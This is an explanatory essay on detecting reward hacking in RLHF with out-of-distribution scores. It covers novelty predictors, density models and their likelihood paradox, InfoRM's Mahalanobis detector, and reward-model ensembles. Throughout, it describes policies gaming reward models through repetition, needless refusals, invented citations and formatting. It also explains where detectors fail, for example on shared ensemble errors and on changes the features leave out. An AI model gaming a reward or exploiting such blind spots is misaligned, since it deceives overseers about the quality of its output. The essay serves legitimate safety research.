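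When the predictor had the reward model's own architecture, its copying loss was 0.127, about half that of the simplified predictors, but final accuracy was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the stronger predictor also copied the features of unfamiliar answers, as Rudolph and colleagues found with images. A simpler predictor may be unable to represent the target even on familiar answers, in which case some of its error reflects difficulty instead of novelty. The copying loss is therefore a poor guide for choosing a predictor. As with choosing the length of an autoencoder's code, a developer needs examples of the failures the detector is supposed to catch.

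### A reward model worse than guessing

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the novelty score alone chose better answers than the novelty score combined with the reward model's score. This suggests that the reward model's scores were a poor guide to answer quality on these benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues identify it as OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, apparently *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023). Its listed training data are comparisons of summaries, answers to questions, synthetic instructions and assistant dialogues, with no mathematics dataset. OpenAssistant reports an accuracy of 99.88% on held-out synthetic pairs but only 62% to 71% on the other three sets, and suspects that some surface pattern in the synthetic pairs reveals the preferred answer. On *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of how often reward models prefer the better of two answers, this model scores 34.0% on reasoning and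 22.8% on difficult chat questions, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

A reward model that scores the worse answer higher two times in three does more harm as N grows, because a larger pool contains more bad answers for it to select. Almost anything that reduces its influence will help, so the large gains at N = 512 are weak evidence about how much the same penalty would help a competent reward model. Yu and colleagues chose this reward model because it did better on GSM8K than two newer ones of similar size, but they report the penalty's effect only for the model they chose.

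The weak reward model can't be the whole explanation, though. At N = 1 there is only one candidate, so all three methods have the same accuracy, which is at most about 17.3% on BigBench-Hard. The novelty score alone reached 22.1% at N = 512, so it must have selected correct answers more often than a random choice would.

The predictor also learns from the policy's answers rather than from the preference data, so its error measures how typical an answer is of the policy. Nearly all the candidates may be unfamiliar relative to the preference data, which seem to include few worked mathematics problems. The score is therefore a poor guide to where raters' judgements support the reward.

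### What the theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers that depends only on a subspace V of familiar directions. The learned reward is also a weighted sum, which agrees with the true reward within V but can be arbitrarily wrong outside it. The predictor trains on data that lie entirely within V.

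As in the example with equal pairs, training then corrects the predictor within V and leaves its random initial weights outside V unchanged. If the networks have enough outputs, the copying error is close to the squared length of the part of an answer that lies outside V, which is the only part the learned reward can get wrong. Penalising the square root of this error gives a true reward that exceeds that of ordinary best-of-N by at least a constant times the square root of log N. As N increases, the shortfall from the best candidate's true reward becomes negligible relative to that reward. Yu and colleagues prove versions of these results for linear networks and for a simple network with one hidden layer.

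They present this as a proof of concept, and it differs from their experiments in several ways. The target in the theorem is a random network, the version that did worse in practice. The theorem's policy can produce answers that vary in every direction, but its predictor is trained only on answers within V. In the experiments, the predictor was trained on the policy's own answers. If the theorem's linear predictor were trained that way, it would learn to copy the target in every direction and the penalty would vanish. The theorem's setting also doesn't reproduce the fall in quality that motivates the method, because the true reward keeps rising, as it does with the independent noise that Gao and colleagues consider.

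One of the theorem's assumptions is that the unfamiliar part of an answer has no bearing on its true reward. Under that assumption, choosing the most familiar candidate is no better than choosing at random. On BigBench-Hard it was better than random, so something outside the theorem must connect familiarity with correctness in the experiments.

### When correct answers are also typical

The most likely connection is formatting. The prompt in the paper's examples requires the final number to follow four hash signs. Yu and colleagues observe that on easier problems most answers contain the correct number but some don't follow this format, and that the novelty score alone can filter those out.

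The paper's case studies fit this explanation. An answer to a laundry problem had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates, although it was wrong and lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. A short, correct and properly formatted answer to a pet shop problem rose from 976th place to first. In the paper's other two examples, the high-reward answer is again wrong and badly formatted, while the familiar one is correct and ends as instructed. These examples can't show whether the detector responded to the bad reasoning or just the missing line.

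Formatting alone could produce a large gain. Suppose a policy omits the final line in 20% of its answers, the grader marks all of these wrong, and 85% of the others are correct. An answer picked at random is correct 68% of the time. A detector that recognises only the missing line raises this to 85%, even if it can't judge arithmetic. Discarding badly formatted answers before applying the reward would be an easy way to check how much of the improvement comes from formatting, but the paper's comparisons don't include this.

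Correct answers can be typical for a second reason. If a policy solves most problems of some kind, its correct solutions will resemble one another, while its mistakes can vary in many ways. This could help on GSM8K, but it is a less convincing explanation on BigBench-Hard, where most of the policy's answers were marked wrong.

The same penalty would do harm where the policy's usual answer is wrong. One high-reward answer in the case studies treats a monthly interest rate as an annual one. If the policy usually made this mistake, prediction error would be low for answers that contain it, and the penalty would fall on the rare answers that avoid it. Good answers can also be unusual because they are better than what the policy normally writes, such as an elegant proof or a careful refusal, and developers use best-of-N to find such answers. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over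 to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested only problems with a single correct answer, where a good answer doesn't need to be unusual.

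## Do density models give unfamiliar inputs low probability?

Density models often give unfamiliar inputs a higher probability density than familiar ones, and fitting the reference data better does not reliably fix this. A density over a reward model's features can give useful warnings of reward hacking, but it misses any change that does not affect those features.

### Estimating a density

A density model estimates how common inputs like x are in the reference data, whereas reconstruction error and prediction error measure how badly a network copies something. The density model's OOD score is −log p(x). In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) credit a 1994 paper by Bishop with the idea of training a density model on a network's training inputs and ignoring the network's predictions wherever the density is low.

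Kernel density estimation, a classical method, puts a small bell curve K on each of the n training examples and averages them:

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

The density is high where many examples lie close together. Estimating it from nearby examples works for inputs with a few dimensions. If we divide each dimension into 10 intervals, inputs of two numbers fall into 100 cells, which a modest dataset can fill. Inputs of 20 numbers fall into 10²⁰ cells, so almost every new input is far from every example.

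Neural density models cope with more dimensions because they learn regularities in the data. An autoregressive model predicts each part of the input from the parts before it, and the log probabilities add up:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

Language models do this with pieces of text, and a model called PixelCNN does it with pixels. A normalising flow uses an invertible function f to turn each input into a list of numbers that should follow a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The density of the input is then

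log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where p_z is the Gaussian density and the last term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 0.5 and f doubles every number. The Gaussian density at 0 is 0.40, but the density of the data there is 0.80, because the same data occupy half the space.

### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

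In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, the photographs of animals and vehicles from the autoencoder experiments, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the 3,072 numbers in an image, so lower values mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images averaged 2.389. The model therefore gave the unfamiliar SVHN images a higher likelihood, by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

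PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder behaved in the same way. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits higher probability than new clothing pictures, at 1.833 against 2.958 bits per dimension (lower means more probable). The failure did not occur in reverse when a model trained on house numbers was tested on CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the CIFAR-10 result almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have removed the gap, which was present throughout training. Images of a single colour had the highest probability of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

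Yet samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, so an input can have a very high density and almost no chance of being sampled.

### Why the densest inputs are not the common ones

The log density of a standard Gaussian is highest at its centre and falls by half the squared distance from it. In 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance of a random sample is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1, so it is nearly always close to 1,000. A typical sample's log density is therefore about 500 nats below the peak, where one nat is a factor of e (about 2.7) in density. Samples still almost never fall near the peak, because the region around it has so little volume. They lie in a thin shell about 31.6 from the centre (the square root of 1,000), and the chance that one lands within half that distance is below 1 in 10¹³⁸. A detector that treats high density as a sign of familiarity would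 therefore rate an input at the exact centre as the most familiar possible, even though it looks like none of the data.

Unfamiliar inputs can score higher than familiar data even when they aren't exactly at the centre. Suppose they have the same mean as the familiar data but half the spread. In each dimension, log density is on average 0.5 nats below its value at the centre for familiar data and 0.125 nats below for unfamiliar inputs, so the unfamiliar inputs score 0.375 nats higher. For an image of 3,072 numbers, the difference adds up to 1,152 nats.

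Nalisnick and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have roughly the same average colours, but house numbers vary less in all three colour channels, by about 18% in total. Nalisnick and colleagues use a crude approximation that treats the log density as a simple curve around the mean image. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, it predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever the network's weights, though it doesn't predict the size of the gap. They tested this directly by fading images towards grey, which shrinks their variance, and the likelihood rose, as the explanation predicts.

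Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) describe the same bias in terms of compression in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. Across a dozen image datasets, models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images that compressed to smaller files, with a correlation below −0.9 between likelihood and file size. When the researchers averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, making the images simpler, the likelihood rose at each step. Reconstruction error has the same weakness, which is why the autoencoders failed to flag plain grey images as unfamiliar.

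Text inputs can also be simple, for example when they repeat a sentence. After a language model has processed the same flattering sentence four times, it gives a fifth repetition a very high probability, so a policy that learns to repeat itself can look more familiar than one that writes normal answers. Length also matters, because every extra word lowers the total log probability. Perplexity, a common measure, removes the effect of length by dividing the log probability by the number of words, but this makes repetition look even more familiar.

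### Would a perfect density model work?

These failures may be due to imperfect models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that models too simple for their data are bound to assign too high a density to some unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example with peaks at −3 and 3, the best-fitting single bell curve is centred at 0, so its density is highest in the gap where data are rare.

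Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the problem would remain even if the model matched the true density. A density is an amount of probability per unit of space, so it depends on how we measure the space. Suppose the density of answer lengths falls as one over the square root of the length. The density per word is then five times as high near 100 words as near 2,500. If we describe the same answers by the logarithm of their length, the density gets multiplied by the length. This new density is equally correct, but it reverses the ranking and is five times as high near 2,500 words as near 100.

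Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data, a detector's classification of an input should not depend on an invertible change of coordinates, because such a change neither adds nor removes information. They then prove that densities violate this principle. For nearly any continuous distribution, there are coordinates in which every input has the same density, and others in which the densities follow almost any chosen ranking. Even if the data must follow a standard Gaussian, one can still rearrange the space so that a familiar input and an outlier swap densities while the overall distribution stays the same.

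These coordinates are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design inputs to fool a detector. But they argue that ordinary coordinates are arbitrary too, since pixel values depend on choices about cameras and image processing. In their example, which uses the usual colour coordinates, nearly all the pixels are shades of near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The near-black shades occupy a thousand times as much colour space as the white, so near-black and white pixels have equal density. A perfect density model flags only the dark grey pixels, although most people would pick out the white ones.

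The theorem does not cover text, because relabelling a discrete input doesn't change its probability. But text has a similar problem, since someone must decide which inputs count as the same. Suppose a policy gives a piece of advice as often as it refuses, but words the advice in a million equally likely ways and always refuses in the same words. Each wording of the advice then has a log probability 13.8 nats below the refusal's. A detector that scores exact wording would rate the advice as far more unusual.

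*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a better fit to familiar data can make detection worse. One experiment used Gaussian densities fitted to the features of an image classifier. The density with the most accurate covariance fitted familiar images best, but detection improved steadily as the covariance moved towards one that ignored the data. The paper also reports that a diffusion transformer, a more modern image model, can fail badly as a detector.

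### Testing for typicality

If familiar inputs lie in a thin shell, a detector can check whether an input's density is typical of the data and flag values that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for batches of M inputs. It flags a batch if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

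H is the average of −log p over the training data. The threshold ε was set by drawing many batches of size M from held-out familiar data and choosing the value that about 1% of them would exceed.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, with about 1% false alarms. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of more kinds of object, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave images of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged about 1% of the letter batches at every batch size. For a Glow trained on faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to H than the average for new faces, so no threshold could have separated the two.

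The test uses only one number per batch, and very different inputs can produce the same number. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, an input with one coordinate of 31.6 and zeros everywhere else has the same density as a typical sample, although that coordinate is more than 31 standard deviations from its mean. The test can also miss unusual answers because it averages over the batch, where an unusually simple answer and an unusually complicated one can cancel out. A developer could still use the test to monitor a policy during reinforcement learning, when large batches of answers are available. It is less suited to best-of-N, where the developer has to judge each answer separately.

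The coordinate problem also affects the typicality test. Le Lan and Dinh point out that in coordinates where every input has the same density, every batch passes. But *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) develops a more general version of the test that worked well in the settings where plain likelihood had failed, and concludes that those failures are not clear evidence of a badly fitted model.

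### Comparing with a second model

Another repair subtracts the part of the likelihood that has little to do with content. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the likelihood of an image under a model of clothing pictures had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black background. Digits have a lot of black background, so they scored well. Ren and colleagues therefore trained a second, background model p₀ on copies of the training data in which they replaced some of the values at random, usually 10% to 20%. The noise destroys the shapes but preserves general statistics such as the amount of background. The score is

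log p(x) − log p₀(x)

and low values indicate unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC for separating clothing from digits rose from 0.089 to 0.994, and for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers it rose from 0.095 to 0.930. On DNA sequences, where the task was to recognise bacteria that scientists had discovered after the training data were collected, it rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of noise with the help of other outliers, such as bacteria from an intermediate period.

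Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with an ordinary file compressor. Their score is −log₂ p(x) minus the compressed size, both in bits per dimension, and a higher score means a less familiar input. Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the density model and 5.5 when compressed, while a house number takes 2.4 under the model and 3.4 when compressed. The photograph scores −2.0 and the house number −1.0, so the house number now counts as less familiar despite its higher likelihood. The table gives the AUROC for two models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after this correction.

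| Outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

The correction nearly solves the cases where outliers are simpler than the familiar data, but it does little when they are about equally complicated. Even the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 overstates how well it detects outliers, because Serrà and colleagues compared outliers with training images, and new CIFAR-10 images, which are not outliers, already reached 0.618 on the same measure. Answers that exploit a reward model may resemble the CIFAR-100 case, because the same policy writes them in the same kind of prose as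 its other answers.

Le Lan and Dinh regard density ratios as more promising than plain densities, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the user must choose the second distribution, which means guessing what outliers look like. For a reward model, this guess could be unusually well informed, because the developer can sample as many examples as they want from the current policy. They could then compare an answer's density under the preference data with its density under that policy. The ratio would flag any difference between the policy's answers and the preference data, including harmless ones such as more frequent bulleted lists. The developer would also have to update it as the policy changed.

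*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that all these repairs reduce a density model to one or a few numbers. Its method uses a model built from many small densities and keeps the response of every part, though it too evaluates batches rather than single inputs. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still tries to repair the original score, using an entropy-based approach. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the fact that the failure is rare in tables of separate measurements. A reward model's features are also a list of numbers, which is one reason to try density models on them.

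### Densities over features

The simplest density model for features is a single Gaussian. Its log density at a feature vector z is

log p(z) = −M(z)²/2 + constant

where M(z) is the Mahalanobis distance, introduced earlier for autoencoder codes, from the mean of the reference features. Ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is therefore the same as ranking them by Gaussian density.

The covariance matters when features vary together. Suppose one feature tracks the length of an answer and another its number of headings, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. A long answer with many headings, at (2, 2), and a short answer with many headings, at (−2, 2), are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because short answers with many headings are very rare in the reference data.

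The Mahalanobis distance stays the same when you change a feature's units or replace the features with independent weighted sums of them. This removes part of the coordinate problem, but taking the logarithm of a feature would still change the ranking.

Results depend heavily on the data. Ren and colleagues also tested Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's last-layer features, using one Gaussian for each familiar class. It reached an AUROC of 0.942 when separating images of clothing from images of digits, but only 0.525 when separating familiar bacteria from new ones, which is barely better than guessing. They suggest that the new bacteria were too closely related to the familiar ones.

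### A reward model with a bottleneck

InfoRM, the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, makes the reward model's features better suited to this kind of detector. Its reward model turns each answer into a code of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from the code alone. For each number, the encoder outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and training uses a random draw from that bell curve. The loss is

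loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + β × (cost of the two codes)

The first part is the usual preference loss. The penalty on a code is its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian, which is the sum of (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)/2 over its numbers. A number with m = 0 and s = 1 is pure noise, so it carries no information about the answer and has no penalty. A number with m = 2 and s = 0.5 is informative and has a penalty of 2.3 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss at β = 0.1, the value that worked best. Training tends to keep information only if it reduces the preference loss by more than the penalty it adds.

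The detector's reference answers come from the policy after fine-tuning on example conversations but before training on rewards. If their codes follow a Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends only on the length of the code. For a code of 128 numbers, the squared distance averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for 1% of the reference answers. The detector flags answers whose squared distance is above such a threshold.

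During reinforcement learning, the share of flagged answers should start near 1%, and a sharp rise suggests that the policy has begun to exploit the reward model. In experiments with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share stayed low at first and then climbed as outliers appeared. Stopping training in response to the rise substantially improved results with an ordinary reward model and worked better than an ordinary KL penalty.

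The method first discards reference answers that lie far from the rest, which makes the Gaussian assumption approximately true. But this also makes the reference data look less varied than they are, so the detector may flag more than the nominal 1% of normal answers. These extra false alarms matter less to a developer who watches for a sudden change than to one who wants to judge a single answer. The detector would also rate an answer with a squared distance near zero from the mean as perfectly familiar, although no normal answer is that close in 128 dimensions.

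Both the bottleneck and the choice of distance mattered. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. In InfoRM's codes, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily under ordinary distance but were clearly separated under Mahalanobis distance. The hacked answers were those GPT-4 had marked for repetition, needless refusals or irrelevant content.

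InfoRM can also subtract the distance from the reward during training, so that the policy maximises r − γM. The table shows how GPT-4 judged the answers of a policy trained with this penalty against those of three alternatives, for Llama2-7B. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 |
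| Average of several reward models | 50.9 / 35.5 / 13.6 | 57.2 / 32.3 / 10.5 |
| InfoRM without the penalty | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |

Most of the advantage over an ordinary reward model seems to come from the bottleneck. The penalty made little difference on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone had already removed the visible hacking. It helped more on harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained. The share of flagged answers stayed low throughout training with the penalty. This is weak evidence of success, because the penalty lowers the same distance that the detector measures.

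### Unfamiliar to the policy or to the raters?

InfoRM uses the fine-tuned policy's answers as its reference data, not the preference data. In the main experiments, the policies learned from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the reward models learned from comparisons that Anthropic collected with its own models. The detector therefore treats a kind of answer as familiar if the fine-tuned policy often writes it, even if raters never compared answers of that kind.

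The paper's theoretical argument for the penalty depends on ignoring this difference. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, r(x) = θ · h(x), and considers every set of weights θ that fits the comparisons reasonably well. The lowest reward that any of these weights gives an answer is the estimated reward minus a multiple of

√(h(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(x))

Here Σ is built from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. The more the pairs differ in a feature, the more tightly the comparisons constrain its weight. If they hardly differ in it, many weights fit, and an answer with an extreme value of that feature could have almost any reward. In this linear setting, the distance therefore measures epistemic uncertainty about the reward, which reconstruction error cannot do.

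The proof arrives at InfoRM's penalty by replacing these differences with the variation among the fine-tuned policy's answers. It assumes that the preference data come from that policy and that the two answers in a pair are independent. But both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share many properties. Suppose mathematics questions always get long answers and greetings always get short ones. Length then varies widely across the dataset but hardly at all within a pair, so the comparisons contain almost no information about how raters value it. Differences in length would still add little to InfoRM's distance, as if length were well understood. A developer with access to the preference data could avoid this substitution by computing Σ from the differences within pairs.

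### What features can hide

Like an autoencoder trained on features, a density model fitted to features misses any information the features leave out. If a reward model judges medical advice by its length and confident tone and ignores the dosage, a correct answer and a dangerous one can have the same reward and the same Mahalanobis distance, however good the reference data are.

Ignoring differences that don't matter to raters is helpful, since a new layout or an unusual name should not set off an alarm. But training can only identify what mattered in the comparisons it had. If none of the answers that raters saw contained invented citations, a feature for invented citations would not help to predict any recorded preference. InfoRM's bottleneck penalizes information, so keeping that feature would add to the penalty without improving the predictions. A policy could later start inventing citations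 without moving the codes of its answers away from the reference data, even though raters would object as soon as they noticed.

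## When does disagreement in an ensemble reveal that a reward is unreliable?

Disagreement reveals an unreliable reward when an ensemble's members make different mistakes. If they all make the same mistake, their scores agree and the detector misses the error. Reward models trained on the same comparisons share many mistakes, particularly if they start from the same pretrained language model, so their agreement does not show that a reward is reliable.

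### Why members agree near the data and differ elsewhere

Many reward functions fit the same comparisons. Suppose each answer has one number for its accuracy and another for its level of detail, and the two numbers are equal in every answer that raters saw. One reward model could score answers by 2 × accuracy, another by accuracy + detail, and a third by 2 × detail. All three give every training answer the same score, so they fit the comparisons equally well. Which one a training run produces depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data.

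An answer with an accuracy of 0 and a detail of 3 breaks the pattern, and the three models score it 0, 3 and 6. An ensemble of K reward models summarises such scores by their mean and their standard deviation:

r̄(x, y) = (1/K) Σₖ rₖ(x, y)

u(x, y) = √( Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1) )

In this example, both equal 3. The standard deviation u, or spread, is the OOD score. It has the same units as the reward, so it is easier to interpret than a reconstruction error or a log density.

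The spread can still miss unfamiliar answers. All three models give a score of 20 to an answer with an accuracy of 10 and a detail of 10, so the spread is zero even if raters never saw a value above 5. That score may be right, but if raters lose patience with so much detail, all three models are wrong by the same amount. The autoencoder in the earlier example also missed an unfamiliar input when it rebuilt the pair (100, 100) perfectly.

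### Ensembles and Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior probability p(r) for each reward function r and updates it using the raters' choices:

p(r | comparisons) ∝ p(r) × Π σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The result is called the posterior distribution, and the spread of an answer's reward under it measures epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) approximates it with an ensemble. The approximation is loose because a handful of members represent an enormous range of possible weights, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to produce reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability.

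An ensemble can nevertheless separate the two kinds of uncertainty that a single reward model mixes together. Let pₖ be member k's predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and let p̄ be the average over members. A standard decomposition, which *RewardUQ* applies to preferences, gives

p̄(1 − p̄) = (variance of pₖ across members) + (average of pₖ(1 − pₖ))

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty about the rater's choice. The first term on the right is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If every member predicts 0.5, the total of 0.25 is entirely aleatoric. If half the members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of that total is epistemic.

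### The arbitrary constant

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so separately trained members can learn different constants. If one member scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4 and another scores them 101.2 and 100.4, the sample standard deviation for each answer is about 71, although both members score the first answer 0.8 higher. A common cautious rule is to take the lowest member's score, which here would always be the first member's, so the ensemble would act as a single model.

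Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a term to the loss for each comparison:

η (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²

They set η to 0.01. The term pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, so both members in the example would give scores near 0.4 and −0.4. *RewardUQ* includes the same term for its ensembles and warns that practitioners often overlook it.

The term acts only on training prompts, so the members' constants can still differ on new kinds of prompt. Subtracting each member's score for a reference answer to the same prompt cancels the constant more directly. Gleave and Irving similarly avoid the problem by measuring the variance of the members' predicted preference probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores.

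### What shared errors do to the spread

Even with the constants aligned, the spread measures only the part of the error that differs between members. Write each member's error as a shared part with variance ρ plus a private part with variance 1 − ρ. Every member's error then has variance 1, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The shared part cancels when we subtract the mean, which leaves

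average squared spread = 1 − ρ

average squared error of the mean = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With five members and a correlation of 0.9, the spread is about √0.1 = 0.32, but the mean is off by about √0.92 = 0.96, so the ensemble looks three times as accurate as it is. The table gives results for other cases.

| Correlation of errors | Spread | Error of the mean, 5 members | Error of the mean, 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
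| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Adding members barely helps when the correlation is high, because averaging removes only the private errors.

The correlation between members' errors may be low for one answer and high for another, which makes the spread hard to correct. If the correlation were 0.9 for every answer, a developer with five members could multiply every spread by three. But if it is 0 for one answer and 0.9 for another, the spreads are 1.00 and 0.32, while the errors of the five-member mean are 0.45 and 0.96. The detector would then flag the answer with the more accurate reward.

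### Does the spread predict errors?

An early use of ensembles in reward learning was to choose questions for raters. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained reward models for simulated robots and Atari games on comparisons between short clips of behaviour. They sampled many pairs of clips, had every member of the ensemble predict which clip a rater would prefer, and sent raters the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving say it improved learning in around three quarters of tasks.

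Gleave and Irving then tried the idea on language models, using human comparisons between summaries. They made copies of a pretrained model with 417 million parameters, gave each a new random output layer, and trained each on its own random half of the comparisons. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one where the copies' predictions had the highest variance, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were not significantly more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

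The spread of the ensemble's predictions could be a good measure of uncertainty and still be a poor guide to which labels to collect, so they also tested directly whether it tracked the ensemble's error. They replaced the human raters with a reward model trained on all the human data, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42.

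Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not correlate perfectly with the actual error, because it gives the typical size of an error and the actual error also depends on chance. The correlation is still low. It rises with the number of members, but this may only be because the spread is estimated with less noise. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the squared spread of 3 members typically misses its expected value by 100%, and that of 42 members by 22%. Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might be enough, but even that many would not reveal an error they all share. They suspect that shared errors are common because every member started from the same pretrained model.

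A more recent test gave a somewhat better result. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and treated a language model's labels as correct. On 37,614 new comparisons, the ensemble was right on 92.0% of the tenth with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the tenth with the highest. The AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones was 0.670. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons, so flagging the tenth with the highest variance would catch about one error in six, and most of the flagged predictions would be right.

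Some of this success probably comes from near-ties. The variance of a probability is largest near 0.5, where a small change in the score difference has the most effect. If the members' score differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, a Bradley-Terry model gives the probabilities a standard deviation of about 0.10 when the average difference is 0, but only about 0.02 when it is 3. Any model also makes the most mistakes on near-ties, so the variance could predict errors to some extent even if the members were equally uncertain about every comparison.

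Formenti and colleagues also trained one policy to write answers that keep disagreement low and another to respond with alternatives that raise it. They set a disagreement threshold that 10% of comparisons exceeded before the policies were trained, and 33.7% exceeded it afterward. The share of all comparisons that were both above the threshold and judged wrongly by the ensemble's average rose from 4.4% to 9.6%, which is useful if the aim is to find errors for raters to correct. But among comparisons above the threshold, the share judged wrongly fell from roughly 44% to 29.7%. Much of the extra disagreement was on comparisons that the average got right.

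### Do ensembles prevent reward hacking?

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles as a protection against reward hacking and reported that they worked very well. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a "gold" reward model took the place of human raters. This model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its preferences had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. The five members of each ensemble shared a pretrained model and all their training data, and differed only in their randomly initialized output layer and the order of the examples.

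They ran best-of-N with N up to 12,500 and combined the members' scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. With clean labels, the gold score did not fall under any of these rules, and the final score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%, but the score fell at high N under plain averaging. These percentages depend on where the gold scale sets zero, so I would put more weight on whether the score fell.

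In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

In the experiments, optimisation also moved the policy towards answers on which the members disagreed more. When the policy maximised the members' average score, the variance between them rose almost threefold with clean labels and about two and a half times with noisy ones. Disagreement must rise in this way if it is to detect reward hacking.

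Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion after varying how much the members had in common. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined each model's starting weights and sample of the pretraining text. They then fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These performed almost equally well on familiar data. The largest reward models for summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

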